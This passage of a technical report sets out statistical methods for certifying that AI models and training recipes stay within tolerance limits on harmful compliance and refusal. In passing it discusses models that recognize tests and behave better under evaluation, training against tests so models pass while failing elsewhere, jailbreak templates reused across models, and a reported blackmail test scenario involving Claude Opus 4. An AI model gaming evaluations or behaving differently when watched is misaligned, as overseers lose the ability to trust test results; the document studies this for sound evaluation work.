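Real models lie between these extremes because their errors overlap, as they did across Chang and colleagues' pretraining runs. In a health care case study, *Allocation Multiplicity* found that choosing among equally good models still left some of the same people without help, partly because biases in the data can make all such models rate certain qualified people as risky. Discouraging reliance on a single model is also impractical, according to *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), when training several costs too much or when only one body makes the decision, as with a country's immigration service.

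Variety makes it easier for attackers to succeed once, but harder for them to repeat that success on a large scale. A disguise that defeats one model works on every copy of it, but may work less well on a model from another training run. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, the best template against one model was usually not the best against a model from another pretraining run.

The case for keeping attack success rates low across all models is strongest where a single success could be catastrophic, because an attacker then needs only one weak model. For fraud or harassment, where damage builds up over many small cases, the difficulty of reusing an attack on other models matters more, and differences between models are easier to accept. They are easiest to accept when a model wrongly refuses a harmless request and the user can turn to another service. If every available service uses the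 same model, the user has no alternative, and the developer should set a stricter limit on such refusals or provide a way to appeal.

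## Deciding whether one model is within tolerance

To check a model against a tolerance limit, the developer needs a decision rule that turns a measured rate and its uncertainty into a pass or a fail. In 2012 JCGM published a guide to such rules for conformity assessment, which means checking whether an item meets a stated requirement. Its worked examples include resistors, ball bearings and motor oil, but the method also works for a saved checkpoint's harmful-compliance rate, once the developer has defined that rate precisely.

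### Acceptance limits and guard bands

For a property that should stay low, the tolerance limit is the highest true value allowed, and the acceptance limit is the highest measured value at which the item passes. The gap between them is the guard band.

Suppose a test gives a measured value y with standard uncertainty u, and the tester knows little else about the item. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that the true value is within an upper tolerance limit T is

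P = Φ( (T − y) / u ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is no greater than z. For P to reach 95%, y must lie at least 1.64 standard uncertainties below the limit, so the acceptance limit is T − 1.64u.

In the invented example, the tolerance limit is 4%. One model's rate has a standard uncertainty of 0.583 percentage points, from chance in the answers, the choice of prompts and the judge. The guard band is 1.64 × 0.583 = 0.96 points, so the acceptance limit is 3.04%. The runs at 1.2%, 1.6%, 1.8% and 2.2% pass. The run at 3.2% fails, although 3.2% is below the tolerance limit, because there is about an 8.5% chance that its true rate is above 4%.

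Other rules give other verdicts:

| Rule | Highest measured rate that passes | Largest chance that a passing model exceeds 4% | Run at 3.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance (no guard band) | 4.00% | 50% | Passes |
| Guard band of 1.64u | 3.04% | 5% | Fails |
| Guard band of 2u | 2.83% | 2.3% | Fails |

Simple acceptance is common in industry but safe only when the uncertainty is small. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body for laboratories, therefore adds a condition. In one of its examples, a vehicle passes if its measured weight is below 2,200 kg and the expanded uncertainty is no more than 100 kg. Without such a condition, the risk of a wrong decision is unknown, and UKAS calls the result worthless.

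The example simplifies by treating the uncertainty as the same at every rate. Chance affects the measured rate more for a model that answers 4% of harmful requests than for one that answers 2%. With 780 test prompts, the uncertainty at the limit is about 0.76 points, and the acceptance limit for the 95% rule falls to about 2.75%.

A guard band can also lie outside the tolerance limit, to protect whoever would suffer from a wrongful rejection. JCGM's example is a speed limit of 100 km/h, enforced with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should act only on readings of 107 km/h or more. Similarly, a regulator who wanted 95% confidence before penalizing the invented developer would act only on measured rates above 4.96%. Between 3.04% and 4.96%, neither the developer nor the regulator can prove their case, so the outcome depends on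 who has the burden of proof.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A guard band moves the acceptance limit, which makes one kind of mistake rarer and another more common. False acceptance means passing an item whose true value is outside the tolerance, and users often bear the consequences. False rejection means failing an item that meets the requirement, and the producer often bears the consequences. A more precise measurement can reduce both mistakes.

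JCGM illustrates the tradeoff with a machine that makes 100 resistors, 90 of which meet their specification. An inspection with narrow guard bands passes 83 good resistors and one bad one, and rejects seven good ones and nine bad ones. The share of shipped resistors that are bad falls from 10% to about 1%, but 44% of the rejected resistors are good.

The number of mistakes also depends on the true rates of the models the process produces. Suppose that true rates from the invented recipe follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2.0% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Out of 1,000 models, about two would exceed 4%. Simple acceptance would reject about 14 models and would probably accept one of the two above 4%. An acceptance limit of 3.04% would accept almost no models above 4% but would reject about 127 models, of which about 125 were within tolerance.

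That is a lot to give up to catch one more bad model, and a developer who was sure of the distribution might reasonably decide against it. But five runs can't make a developer sure, because they are consistent with a between-run standard deviation of up to 2.2 points. At just 1.4 points, nearly 80 models in 1,000 would exceed the limit. The 95% rule has the advantage of not depending on the recipe's spread.

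A two-sided range needs a guard band at each end, which can use up most of the range. Suppose a developer wants a political agreement score between 45% and 55% and tests it with 400 independent questions. The standard uncertainty is √(0.25/400), or 2.5 points, which is a quarter of the range's width. Under JCGM's 95% rule, the model then passes only if it scores between about 49.5% and 50.5%, the middle tenth of the range. With 1,600 questions, the passing scores run from about 47.1% to 52.9%.

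Decision rules can also set conditions on the judge. In an example from UKAS, a smell test counts only if the human examiner has shown at least 99.5% reliability in a daily proficiency test. A developer could require a judge model to reach a stated level of agreement with human labels before each round of testing.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

When the tolerance is a margin relative to an approved model, developers often use the wrong test to compare a new model with it. An ordinary significance test assumes that the two models are the same and measures the evidence against that assumption. A small or noisy test seldom produces enough evidence to reject it. If the developer treats the lack of a significant difference as a pass, a model is therefore most likely to pass when the test is least informative.

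Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, illustrate the error with heart rates in two small groups of people. The difference isn't significant (p = 0.28), so a careless author might write that heart rate did not differ. But if differences above three beats per minute matter, the data can't rule out one that large, and we don't yet know whether the groups differ by an amount that matters.

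Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption. The tester assumes that the models differ by at least the margin m, and the data have to refute that. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out the usual method, two one-sided tests. With a measured difference d (new model minus approved model) and a standard error SE, the tester calculates

z₁ = (d + m) / SE and z₂ = (d − m) / SE.

We can reject the possibility that the new model's rate is lower by m or more if z₁ is at least 1.64, and that it is higher by m or more if z₂ is at most −1.64. The models count as equivalent only if both tests succeed, which happens exactly when the whole 90% interval, d ± 1.64 · SE, lies between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error. The true difference can't be beyond both limits, −m and m, at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is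 at most 5%.

Suppose the invented developer has approved the run at 1.8%, wants to replace it with the run at 2.2%, and has set a margin of 1 point. Both models had the same prompts and judge, so only the unshared noise of 0.3 points in each rate matters, and the standard error is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.424 points. The 90% interval for the difference is 0.4 ± 0.7, or −0.3 to 1.1 points. Its upper end is beyond the margin, so the test doesn't show equivalence. The first of the two tests succeeds (z₁ = 3.30), but the second doesn't (z₂ = −1.41).

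An ordinary test finds no significant difference either, since the 0.4-point difference is less than one standard error from zero. Lakens calls this outcome undetermined. If the true difference is 0.4 points, the developer would need about three times as many responses for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

A difference can also be statistically detectable and still fall within tolerance. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether 12 models' scores in the two languages were equivalent within a margin of 10 points. Four models showed a statistically detectable difference, but none of these differences was larger than 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed the equivalence test. A large enough safety test will detect differences between almost any two training runs, so a detectable difference is not by itself a reason to reject a replacement.

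A developer who cares only about deterioration can drop the first test and check only whether the upper end of the interval is below the margin. The hospital in the invented example uses the 1.2% model and accepts an increase of up to 1.2 points. The 2.2% model is only 1.0 point higher, but the upper end of the interval is 1.7 points, so the hospital can't yet rely on that model.

### How large an equivalence test must be

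Evaluators have to record the margin before the test, because anyone who sees the interval first can choose a margin just wide enough to contain it. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use software tools, reports that five effects lay within 7 points of zero, but labels the result exploratory because a reviewer suggested the margin after the main results were in. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin that its data would support for each comparison, but presents these figures only as effect sizes that the data exclude and does not claim equivalence.

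Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited published claims that a compressed model, whose weights take up less memory, performs as well as the original. None of the 16 eligible claims came with a margin set in advance or with the item-by-item results needed to check the claim. Test size was less of a problem. Of the 11 claims that Singh could assess, ten came from tests that were large enough by the audit's standard for a margin of 2 points, and the eleventh was borderline.

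Singh calculates the number of test items as

n = p · (1.64 + 0.84)² / m²,

where p is the share of items on which exactly one of the two models is correct. The 0.84 is meant to give an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, p was typically 14% for a compressed model and its original. That gives 2,164 items for a margin of 2 points, 962 for 3 points and 8,656 for 1 point, since halving the margin quadruples the number. A tester who ignored the pairing and treated the two sets of answers as unrelated would ask for 7,727 items at 2 points.

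These counts look too low. When the true difference is zero, chance can push the result past either end of the range, so Lakens splits the 20% risk of failure between the two ends and uses 1.28 instead of 0.84. This raises the required number of items from 2,164 to about 3,000. With Singh's number, the chance of showing equivalence is only about 60%. Both formulas assume no true difference, and any real difference would require still more items.

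The same formula works for refusals, with p as the share of harmful prompts that only one of the models answers. Suppose two models each answer 2% of prompts, and 60% of the prompts each one answers are also answered by the other, so p is 1.6%. With Lakens's figure, a margin of 1 percentage point takes about 1,370 prompts, and a margin of 0.1 percentage points takes about 137,000. The developer should measure p on the models being compared, because retrained models may disagree more than a model and its compressed copy.

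An equivalence test on the average doesn't show that two models behave alike case by case. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from public records, and in 145 of them the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In 128 of those 145, the two models got different items right. In one of Singh's own experiments, two compressed versions of a model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, yet on 17.7% of the problems one was right and the other wrong. Changing the random sample of text used in compression reversed which method scored higher in five of eight such experiments. Singh therefore asks developers to report the share of changed items alongside the difference in averages, and to publish results for each item.

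The scoring must also be identical for both models. In one of Singh's tests, changing the rule for extracting the final answer raised a model's measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs.

### When a test finds no failures

For the rarest and most serious acts, the usual result is zero failures, and the formulas above break down because the measured rate has no visible spread. A simpler argument gives an upper bound. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of no failures in N independent trials is (1 − r)^N. Setting this to 5% gives

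r = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

By the rule of three, after N trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/N. For 3,000 prompts, this bound is the 0.1% given earlier. To support the limit of 0.0004% for an extremely severe harm, the developer would need about 750,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in N trials raises the bound to about 4.7/N.

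The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the prompts are a random sample of those the model will receive. Safety tests often break both assumptions. For example, many of Chang and colleagues' prompts reuse the same 91 templates. If failure depended entirely on the template, those prompts would amount to only 91 independent trials, and a test with no failures would show only that fewer than about 3% of such templates cause failures.

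Attackers don't choose prompts at random, so a 0.1% bound on the failure rate for sampled prompts doesn't limit an attacker's chance of success. If the judge misses half of all real failures, the bound doubles to 6/N. A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use may also behave better in the test, in which case no number of trials can establish how often it fails in ordinary use.

### Testing many behaviors at once

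A developer with 20 tolerances makes 20 decisions, and the overall error rates depend on how the developer combines them. If a release requires a pass on every behavior, a model that exceeds one of the limits still has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, because it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit. But false rejection becomes common. If a good model has a 95% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it passes all 20 only 36% of the time.

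The chance of at least one false pass grows when the developer makes a separate claim about each behavior. If a model is exactly at the limit on all 20 behaviors, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one test, and a report that lists the passes would include a claim the evidence doesn't support. The usual correction divides the 5% error allowance among the claims, so with 20 claims each test would get 0.25%. In the invented example, this would widen the guard band from 0.96 to 1.64 points and lower the acceptance limit to 2.36%. *PRISM* made five equivalence claims and allowed each test a 1% error, so it used 98% intervals instead of 90%. *NOLLI* corrected its tests for comparing 12 models.

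Before testing, the developer should decide whether it will make one release decision that depends on all the tests or publish a list of separate guarantees. The release decision needs more precise measurements to keep good models from failing, while the separate guarantees need wider guard bands.

### Training and choosing until the tests pass

All these error rates apply only if the developer tests one model once. A developer might instead test ten checkpoints, all with true rates at the 4% limit, and release whichever passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%, compared with 5% for a single checkpoint.

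The measured rate of a selected checkpoint is also too low on average, because selection favors lucky results. The size of this bias depends on how much the candidates' true rates differ. Among the five invented runs, about 84% of the variance in measured rates comes from real differences between the runs, so the best run, measured at 1.2%, is likely to have a true rate of about 1.3%, apart from errors that all five share. Successive checkpoints from a single run may differ much less. If their true rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 points and the measurement noise has one of 0.3, only a tenth of the best checkpoint's apparent advantage is real. Retesting the selected checkpoint on new prompts removes this bias, as long as the developer doesn't use the new result to choose again.

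Training against the tests does more lasting damage. A developer who sees a model fail on certain prompts will tend to add similar examples to the training data. The model may then learn little beyond those cases, so that it passes the test but still fails on other kinds of prompts.

In 2025 a critic objected to how Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4. The model's system card, which reports the tests, described running the same evaluations on many snapshots during training and using the results to guide training. The critic argued that if the company continues until most tests pass and then releases that snapshot, a pass is guaranteed and is no longer good evidence of alignment. A model that had effectively memorized the tested cases would pass, and so would a deceptive model that recognized tests. The released model might also just be the first to pass by luck, while other models from the same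 process often failed similar tests. The critic suggested holding back some evaluations, ideally until all training was over.

Two of the assessment's co-authors replied that this was not a good description of their work. They had relied mostly on adaptive methods, such as automated searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and less on fixed sets of prompts. They had also declined to train away some of the problems they found. For example, they didn't understand why the model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, and they considered training on similar scenarios too narrow a fix. They also had not offered the assessment as a safety case, an argument that the model is safe to release.

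They conceded, however, that they hadn't set any evaluations aside until the end, although they gave more weight to those that had influenced training less. Searching until the best attacks stop working has much the same weakness as training against a fixed test, but the weakness appears later. They also agreed that the critic's description fit some ordinary behaviors, including refusing harmful requests.

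Refusal is the behavior that tests are most likely to overstate, because developers train for it deliberately and can measure it at every snapshot. Developers should therefore use a separate set of prompts for the final decision on whether a model is within its refusal tolerance, including some kinds of requests and disguises that never appeared in training. They should replace this set once its results have influenced a model.

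### After a failure

If a model fails a test, the developer can test it again, retrain it, restrict its use, or reject it. Testing again is legitimate only under a rule written beforehand, because a developer who may retest at will can continue until the model passes by luck. In an example from UKAS, a pressure must not exceed 120 kPa. A reading of up to 120 passes, one above 130 fails, and anything in between leads to a retest, provided that the measurement is precise enough.

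A rule for the invented example could allow one retest, with four times as many prompts, all new, for any model measured at 4% or less. To keep the total risk of false acceptance at 5%, the developer could allow 2.5% for each test, which raises the multiplier from 1.64 to 1.96. The acceptance limit would be 2.86% for the first test and 3.23% for the second, because the larger test reduces the uncertainty to 0.39 points. The run at 3.2% would fail the first test and get the retest. If it measured 3.2% again, it would narrowly pass because the larger test gives a more precise estimate at the same 2.5% risk.

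Retraining with a new seed makes sense if most runs of the same training recipe pass, as four of the five invented runs do. But retraining until a model passes is a form of selection, so each new model needs fresh test prompts, a new search for weaknesses and a retuned filter. If many runs fail, the problem is in the recipe, and retraining with another seed hides it without fixing it.

Restricting how a model is used can justify a tolerance limit high enough for the evidence to show that the model meets it. For the model with a measured rate of 3.2%, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 4.16% (3.2 + 0.96). The 4% limit was based on 2,000 harmful requests a month and a filter that catches 75% of harmful answers. A limit of 4.16% would be justified if the model received about 4% fewer harmful requests, or if the filter caught 76% of harmful answers. The developer has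 to demonstrate either change with new measurements. Customers with a stricter margin, such as the hospital, can stay on the approved model.

The developer should reject a model when the behavior has a near-zero tolerance and the failure is confirmed, since a known route to mass casualties is unacceptable even if the model passes a retest by chance or is released to fewer people. The developer should keep the rejected model's results with those of the released models, because a failure rate calculated only from released models would make the training recipe look more reliable than it is.

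## Certifying a training recipe from a few runs

Certifying a training recipe requires a claim about models that haven't been trained yet, not just the checkpoint tested. For example, the claim might be that at least 95% of future runs will answer no more than 4% of harmful requests. In manufacturing terms, the recipe is a production process and each training run is an item. JCGM's guide to decision rules concentrates on single items, and *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (Göb, Uhlig and Colson, 2024) extends it to finished lots and to the process that makes them. Assessing a process means estimating the share of items that fail, and the uncertainty comes from having sampled only some of them.

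### When a certificate is worth having

For a company that trains one model a year, thoroughly testing the deployed checkpoint is enough, because users never interact with the models it might have trained instead. The money for extra runs would be better spent on more prompts and better judges. Göb and colleagues note that ISO likewise has a separate sampling standard for isolated lots, alongside the one for a continuing series of lots from a known process.

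The objection fails when there are more models than anyone can test. Suppose customers fine-tune a developer's model into 10,000 variants. The developer can't search each one for weaknesses, but it can test a random sample. If it tests 59 variants and all of them are within the limit, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the 10,000 are. Up to 500 variants could still be above the limit, so the developer may need a larger sample if each of them could do serious harm. The sample also has to come from real customer jobs chosen at random, because repeating one job with 59 seeds would leave out the differences between customers' data.

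The objection also fails when a promise covers models that haven't been trained yet. A developer that retrains every few weeks may want to sign a year-long contract with a hospital, and a laboratory that publishes a recipe can't test the models that others will build from it.

Even when only one model is deployed, its training recipe's track record affects how much a passed test proves. Suppose a test catches 80% of models with a hidden defect and passes every sound model. If 1% of the recipe's runs produce the defect, a model that passes has a 0.2% chance of having it. If 20% of runs do, the chance is 4.8%. The track record matters most for defects that tests often miss, such as behaving well only when the model recognizes a test, and matters little for a rate that the developer can measure closely on the checkpoint itself.

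### The highest of n runs

A statistical tolerance bound is a value that a stated share of all future runs will not exceed, with a stated level of confidence. The bound describes what a recipe produces. The developer decides what to permit by setting a tolerance limit, and the recipe passes if the bound is no higher than that limit.

The simplest bound is the highest rate observed so far. Let q be the unknown rate that a share p of all possible runs stay below. The highest of n runs is below q only if every one of them is. If the runs are independent, that happens with probability pⁿ. The highest observed value therefore covers at least a share p of future runs with confidence

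1 − pⁿ.

Setting the confidence to 95% gives p = 0.05^(1/n):

| Runs | Share of future runs covered, at 95% confidence | Chance that the next run exceeds the highest so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 25% |
| 5 | 55% | 17% |
| 10 | 74% | 9% |
| 59 | 95% | 1.7% |
| 299 | 99% | 0.3% |

The last column is 1/(n + 1), because each of n + 1 runs is equally likely to be the highest. For the invented recipe, whose five runs had rates from 1.2% to 3.2%, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 55% of future runs will be at or below 3.2%. Without further assumptions, five runs can't support a stronger claim about the 3.2% rate at this confidence.

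This applies the rule of three to training runs instead of prompts. To use it, the developer needs to know only that every run met the limit, not the exact rates.

The 59-run rule is well established in nuclear safety. An analyst draws the uncertain inputs at random, runs a computer simulation of a reactor accident 59 times, and compares the worst result, such as the highest temperature of the fuel's metal casing, with the regulatory limit. The number 59 does not depend on how the results are distributed. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), published by Spain's nuclear regulator, traces the rule to the statistician Samuel Wilks, who in 1941 solved a problem posed by Walter Shewhart, a founder of statistical quality control. The German company GRS began applying the solution to reactor accident simulations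 at the end of the 1980s, and most methods of this kind later adopted it.

Mendizábal Sanz stresses that the sample must be truly random. A developer would therefore have to choose the seeds in advance and count every run, including those that went wrong. Two of the ten largest Pythia runs had sudden spikes in training error. If a recipe goes wrong in 20% of runs, a developer who does five runs will miss the problem a third of the time, and one who restarts failed runs without recording them will always miss it.

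The rule can also fail good recipes because it tends to overestimate the 95th percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, applied it to a standard normal distribution, whose 95th percentile is 1.645. The 59-run estimate was 2.313, about 41% too high. A recipe with only 2% of its runs over the limit comfortably meets the 95% requirement, but has just a 30% chance of getting through 59 runs without a failure. A developer can allow one failure by planning 93 runs, or two by planning 124. With 93 runs, the same recipe's chance of passing rises to 44%. As with retests of a single model, the developer has to set the number of runs and allowed failures beforehand.

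### Assuming a normal distribution

A developer can get more out of five runs by assuming that their rates follow a normal distribution. The bound is then

x̄ + k · s,

where x̄ is the mean of the observed rates and s is their standard deviation. If both were known exactly, k would be 1.645 for 95% coverage. It has to be larger because a few runs may have an unusually low mean, an unusually small spread, or both. The exact value is t/√n, where t is the 95th percentile of a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality parameter 1.645√n. For 95% coverage at 95% confidence, the tables in *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* give 7.655 for three runs, 5.145 for four, 4.202 for five and 3.707 for six.

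The invented rates have a mean of 2.0% and a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points, so the bound is 2.0 + 4.2 × 0.76 = 5.2%. The recipe therefore fails a 4% limit, even though all five of its runs met it.

The recipe fails because five runs can't rule out a much wider spread, which doesn't mean that the recipe is bad. If the mean and standard deviation were exactly right, only about 0.4% of runs would exceed 4%. If further runs left both figures unchanged, the recipe would pass after 14 runs in total.

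The verdict depends heavily on what the developer promises. With the same five rates:

| Promise | Bound |
|---|---|
| 95% of future runs, with 95% confidence | 5.2% |
| 90% of future runs, with 95% confidence | 4.6% |
| 75% of future runs, with 95% confidence | 3.6% |
| 95% of future runs, with 75% confidence | 3.9% |
| The next run only, with 95% confidence | 3.8% |

The last row uses a different formula, x̄ + 2.13 · s · √(1 + 1/n), which applies to a single future run. A developer who will retrain only once more could therefore promise a model below 4%, but one who will retrain indefinitely couldn't promise that 95% of models will be below 4%. As with an equivalence margin, the developer has to set the coverage and confidence in advance, based on how much harm a model above the limit could do.

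These bounds also leave out errors shared by all five measurements, which come from the choice of prompts and the judge's bias. In the uncertainty budget for this example, those errors combine to 0.5 points. A cautious remedy is to subtract a guard band of 0.8 points (1.64 × 0.5) from the limit and require the bound to be at or below 3.2%. None of the promises in the table would then pass.

### Skewed rates

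Harmful-compliance rates close to zero are unlikely to follow a normal distribution. They can't fall below zero but can rise a long way, so high values tend to lie further from the middle than low ones. The invented rates have this shape, with the highest 1.2 points above the mean and the lowest 0.8 points below it.

The usual remedy is to transform the rates, calculate the bound and transform it back. On the log-odds scale, ln[r/(1 − r)], the five rates have a mean of −3.95 and a standard deviation of 0.374. The bound is −3.95 + 4.202 × 0.374 = −2.37, which corresponds to a rate of 8.5%, compared with 5.2% on the original scale. The bound for the next run alone rises from 3.8% to 4.4%, so that promise fails as well.

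Five values are too few to show which scale is right. The choice matters because the bound lies far beyond the highest observed rate, where it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. A developer could look for evidence of that shape in a larger set of runs that need less compute, such as repeated fine-tuning, and should settle on a scale before seeing the rates. Without such evidence, the log-odds scale is the safer choice for a rate near zero.

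No transformation helps if a recipe usually works but occasionally fails badly. The failures form a second cluster in the distribution, and if five runs all miss it, their small spread will produce a misleadingly good bound. The 59-run rule remains valid in this case because it makes no assumption about the distribution's shape.

### What the runs cost

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the few public examples of repeated pretraining at a useful size. The team trained ten models, each with seven billion weights, on 210 billion tokens each. Each run used 256 A100 graphics processors for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,300 GPU-hours. At that rate, 59 runs would take about 900,000 GPU-hours, or almost five months if run one after another on 256 processors.

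Those models were small and briefly trained. OLMo 2, an open model family, includes a model of similar size trained on four trillion tokens, about 19 times as many. The developer of a leading model would have to repeat its full training run, the most expensive thing it does, dozens of times, and the recipe would be out of date by the time it finished.

The ten runs also show that even an expensive experiment can be narrow. Madaan and colleagues changed only the initial weights and kept the data order fixed, so their spread omits variation from data order. They measured abilities, not refusals. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.21 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of about 10,000 sentence completions, and 2.15 points on COPA, which has 100 questions. If they had measured a safety behavior, ten runs would have given a distribution-free bound for 74% of future runs.

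Certifying a recipe takes more runs than estimating its average, because a certificate concerns the worst few percent of runs, which a small sample rarely contains. Chang and colleagues extrapolate that twelve pretraining runs would reduce the error in the average to one point.

### Cheaper substitutes

The most practical substitute is to repeat only the post-training. At the compute used per round in Chang and colleagues' experiments, 59 rounds of post-training would take about 1,770 GPU-hours, less than two and a half pretraining runs would take, so the 59-run rule would be feasible.

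The error depends on what the developer claims. If the certificate covers only future post-training runs on one saved base model, no source of variation is missing from the estimate. This is often the claim a developer needs, since it can retrain many times from the same base. If the certificate also covers new pretraining runs, the estimated spread will be too small. Chang and colleagues roughly estimate that repeating post-training alone would miss about 63% of the variance in average rates that is due to chance in training.

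Repeating only fine-tuning still reveals variation that one run can't. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this, the spread between models was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. Two runs are too few, however, because the tolerance factor k for 95% coverage at 95% confidence would be about 26. *Safety for Whom?* used two seeds and calls the result a sensitivity check, not a robust estimate of variance.

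Another substitute needs no additional training because it uses the checkpoints that developers save during a run. Test scores go up and down from one checkpoint to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measure this noise as the standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores, divided by their mean. To compare it with the effect of a new seed, they trained 20 models with one billion weights each. Ten differed only in their initial weights and ten only in data order. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the variation in noise from initial weights and 86% of the variation in noise from data order (R² values).

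The high R² values mean that tests whose scores vary more between late checkpoints also tend to vary more between seeds, but not that the two kinds of noise are the same size. If the spread between seeds were always three times the spread between checkpoints, R² would be 100%, but a developer who used the checkpoint spread in place of the seed spread would set the bound far too low. The comparison covered tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, not safety.

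The method is also doubtful for refusals because late checkpoints come from the same pretraining run and probably share many of its particular weaknesses. Chang and colleagues could recognize a model's pretraining run from the prompts it answered. The checkpoints would also need post-training before they refused anything, which adds cost. Checkpoint noise is more useful for deciding which behaviors are worth the cost of full repeated runs. A behavior that varies widely between late checkpoints is a good candidate, but a stable one may still need those runs.

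A developer could also repeat the recipe with smaller models. Some effects do appear at several sizes, as the difference between changing the pretraining run and changing only the post-training seed did in Chang and colleagues' models with 150 million, 300 million and one billion weights. The amount of noise is harder to carry over. Heineman and colleagues measured checkpoint noise in four sizes of OLMo 2, as a percentage of the average score:

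| Test | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 25.0% | 6.9% | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Noise in mathematics was about six times as high in the smallest model as in the largest, partly because noise was expressed as a percentage of the average score, and the smallest model's average was low. On MMLU, noise more than doubled, then fell, then doubled again as model size increased. A developer who had measured only the smallest model would have overestimated the 32-billion-weight model's noise in mathematics and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. Small models could still reveal, before the large run, that a recipe sometimes fails badly.

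The last substitute is to pool evidence from earlier recipes. Most of the penalty in k comes from not knowing the standard deviation, and past runs can help to estimate it. If recipe j had nⱼ runs with standard deviation sⱼ, the pooled estimate is

s² = Σⱼ (nⱼ − 1) sⱼ² / Σⱼ (nⱼ − 1).

Suppose the hypothetical developer has three runs from each of 25 earlier recipes, and the pooled standard deviation, including the five new runs, is again 0.76 points. For the new recipe, k falls from 4.2 to about 2.5, which lowers the bound from 5.2% to 3.9%. The recipe now passes without extra runs, though this does not yet allow for shared measurement error.

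Pooling is reliable only if the recipes have the same spread. If the new recipe's true standard deviation were 1.5 points instead, with the same mean, about one future run in ten would exceed 3.9%. The evidence so far is discouraging, since changing the style of the training answers in Han's experiments with Korean models altered the range between seeds by a factor of 20. Pooling is most defensible when the recipes differ only slightly and have similar measured spreads, and the developer should check the new recipe's spread against the pooled figure.

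Göb and colleagues offer a Bayesian version for pass-or-fail results, using a beta distribution to describe prior knowledge of the share of runs that fail. In the simplest form, the distribution's first parameter is 1 and its second is b. After n runs without a failure, the probability that at most 5% of runs fail is then 1 − 0.95^(b + n). For five runs to bring this probability to 95%, b must be at least 54. With b = 54, the probability is already 93.7% before the first run, and five runs without a failure raise it only to 95.2%, so the certificate would rest almost entirely on the earlier evidence. Göb and colleagues insist that a prior come from accumulated data or, failing that, a structured survey of experts, rather than arbitrary conjecture.

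### The comparison with biological medicines

Makers of vaccines, antibodies and other biological medicines also have to vouch for a variable process, because they use living cells whose output differs from batch to batch. Regulators therefore approve the manufacturing process together with the product, and inspect the factory. The maker has to show that the process works at full scale, traditionally by producing three good batches in a row, and then test every batch before release. For many vaccines, a government laboratory also checks each batch.

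By the distribution-free bound, three good batches show with 95% confidence only that at least 37% of future batches will be good. Regulators can accept so few because the maker also understands which conditions affect the product, monitors them during production, and tests the result.

A developer can combine evidence in the same way. Under the 95% rule for a single checkpoint, a model above the tolerance limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the developer knows nothing about the recipe, up to 5% of training runs could therefore lead to the release of a model above the limit. If five earlier runs were all truly within the limit, then with 95% confidence at most 45% of future runs exceed it, and the 5% bound falls to 0.45 × 0.05, or 2.3%. After 59 such runs, it would fall to 0.25%. Testing each checkpoint provides most of the protection, and a few runs of the recipe add to it at a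 price some developers could afford.

AI developers differ from vaccine manufacturers in several ways, some of which favor the developer. Testing a vial of vaccine destroys it, so a manufacturer can examine only a small part of each batch. A developer can test the weights it will deploy as often as it likes, then copy them exactly for every user. One well-tested model can do the job of thousands of batches, so the developer has less need to certify the training process.

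Monitoring during production works less well for models than for vaccines. A vaccine maker can watch temperature, acidity and contamination, whose effects on the product are largely known. Training error is easy to watch but gives little information about refusals, and in Lu and colleagues' experiment, six branches that looked alike after supervised fine-tuning diverged at the next stage. Models also face attackers who search for the prompts that defeat a particular model, while patients don't search for defective vials.

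The biggest difference is that developers usually change the recipe when they retrain, whereas a drug maker runs an approved process largely unchanged for years. Göb and colleagues' calculations also assume a single, stable process. The old certificate therefore doesn't automatically cover a new version of the recipe. When a maker of biological medicines changes its process, it has to show that the product is still comparable, and riskier changes require more evidence. A developer could adopt the same practice. Correcting a few documents might require one new run and a comparison with the earlier spread. New safety data would require a new set of post-training runs, because it altered refusals more than a new pretraining run did in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

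## What regulators and developers now require

Regulators mostly approve the model that people will use, or the changes its developer plans to make. European aviation guidance also calls for applicants to analyze how stable their training is. Under all these rules the developer proposes the limits, though they sometimes need a regulator's approval.

### Medical devices

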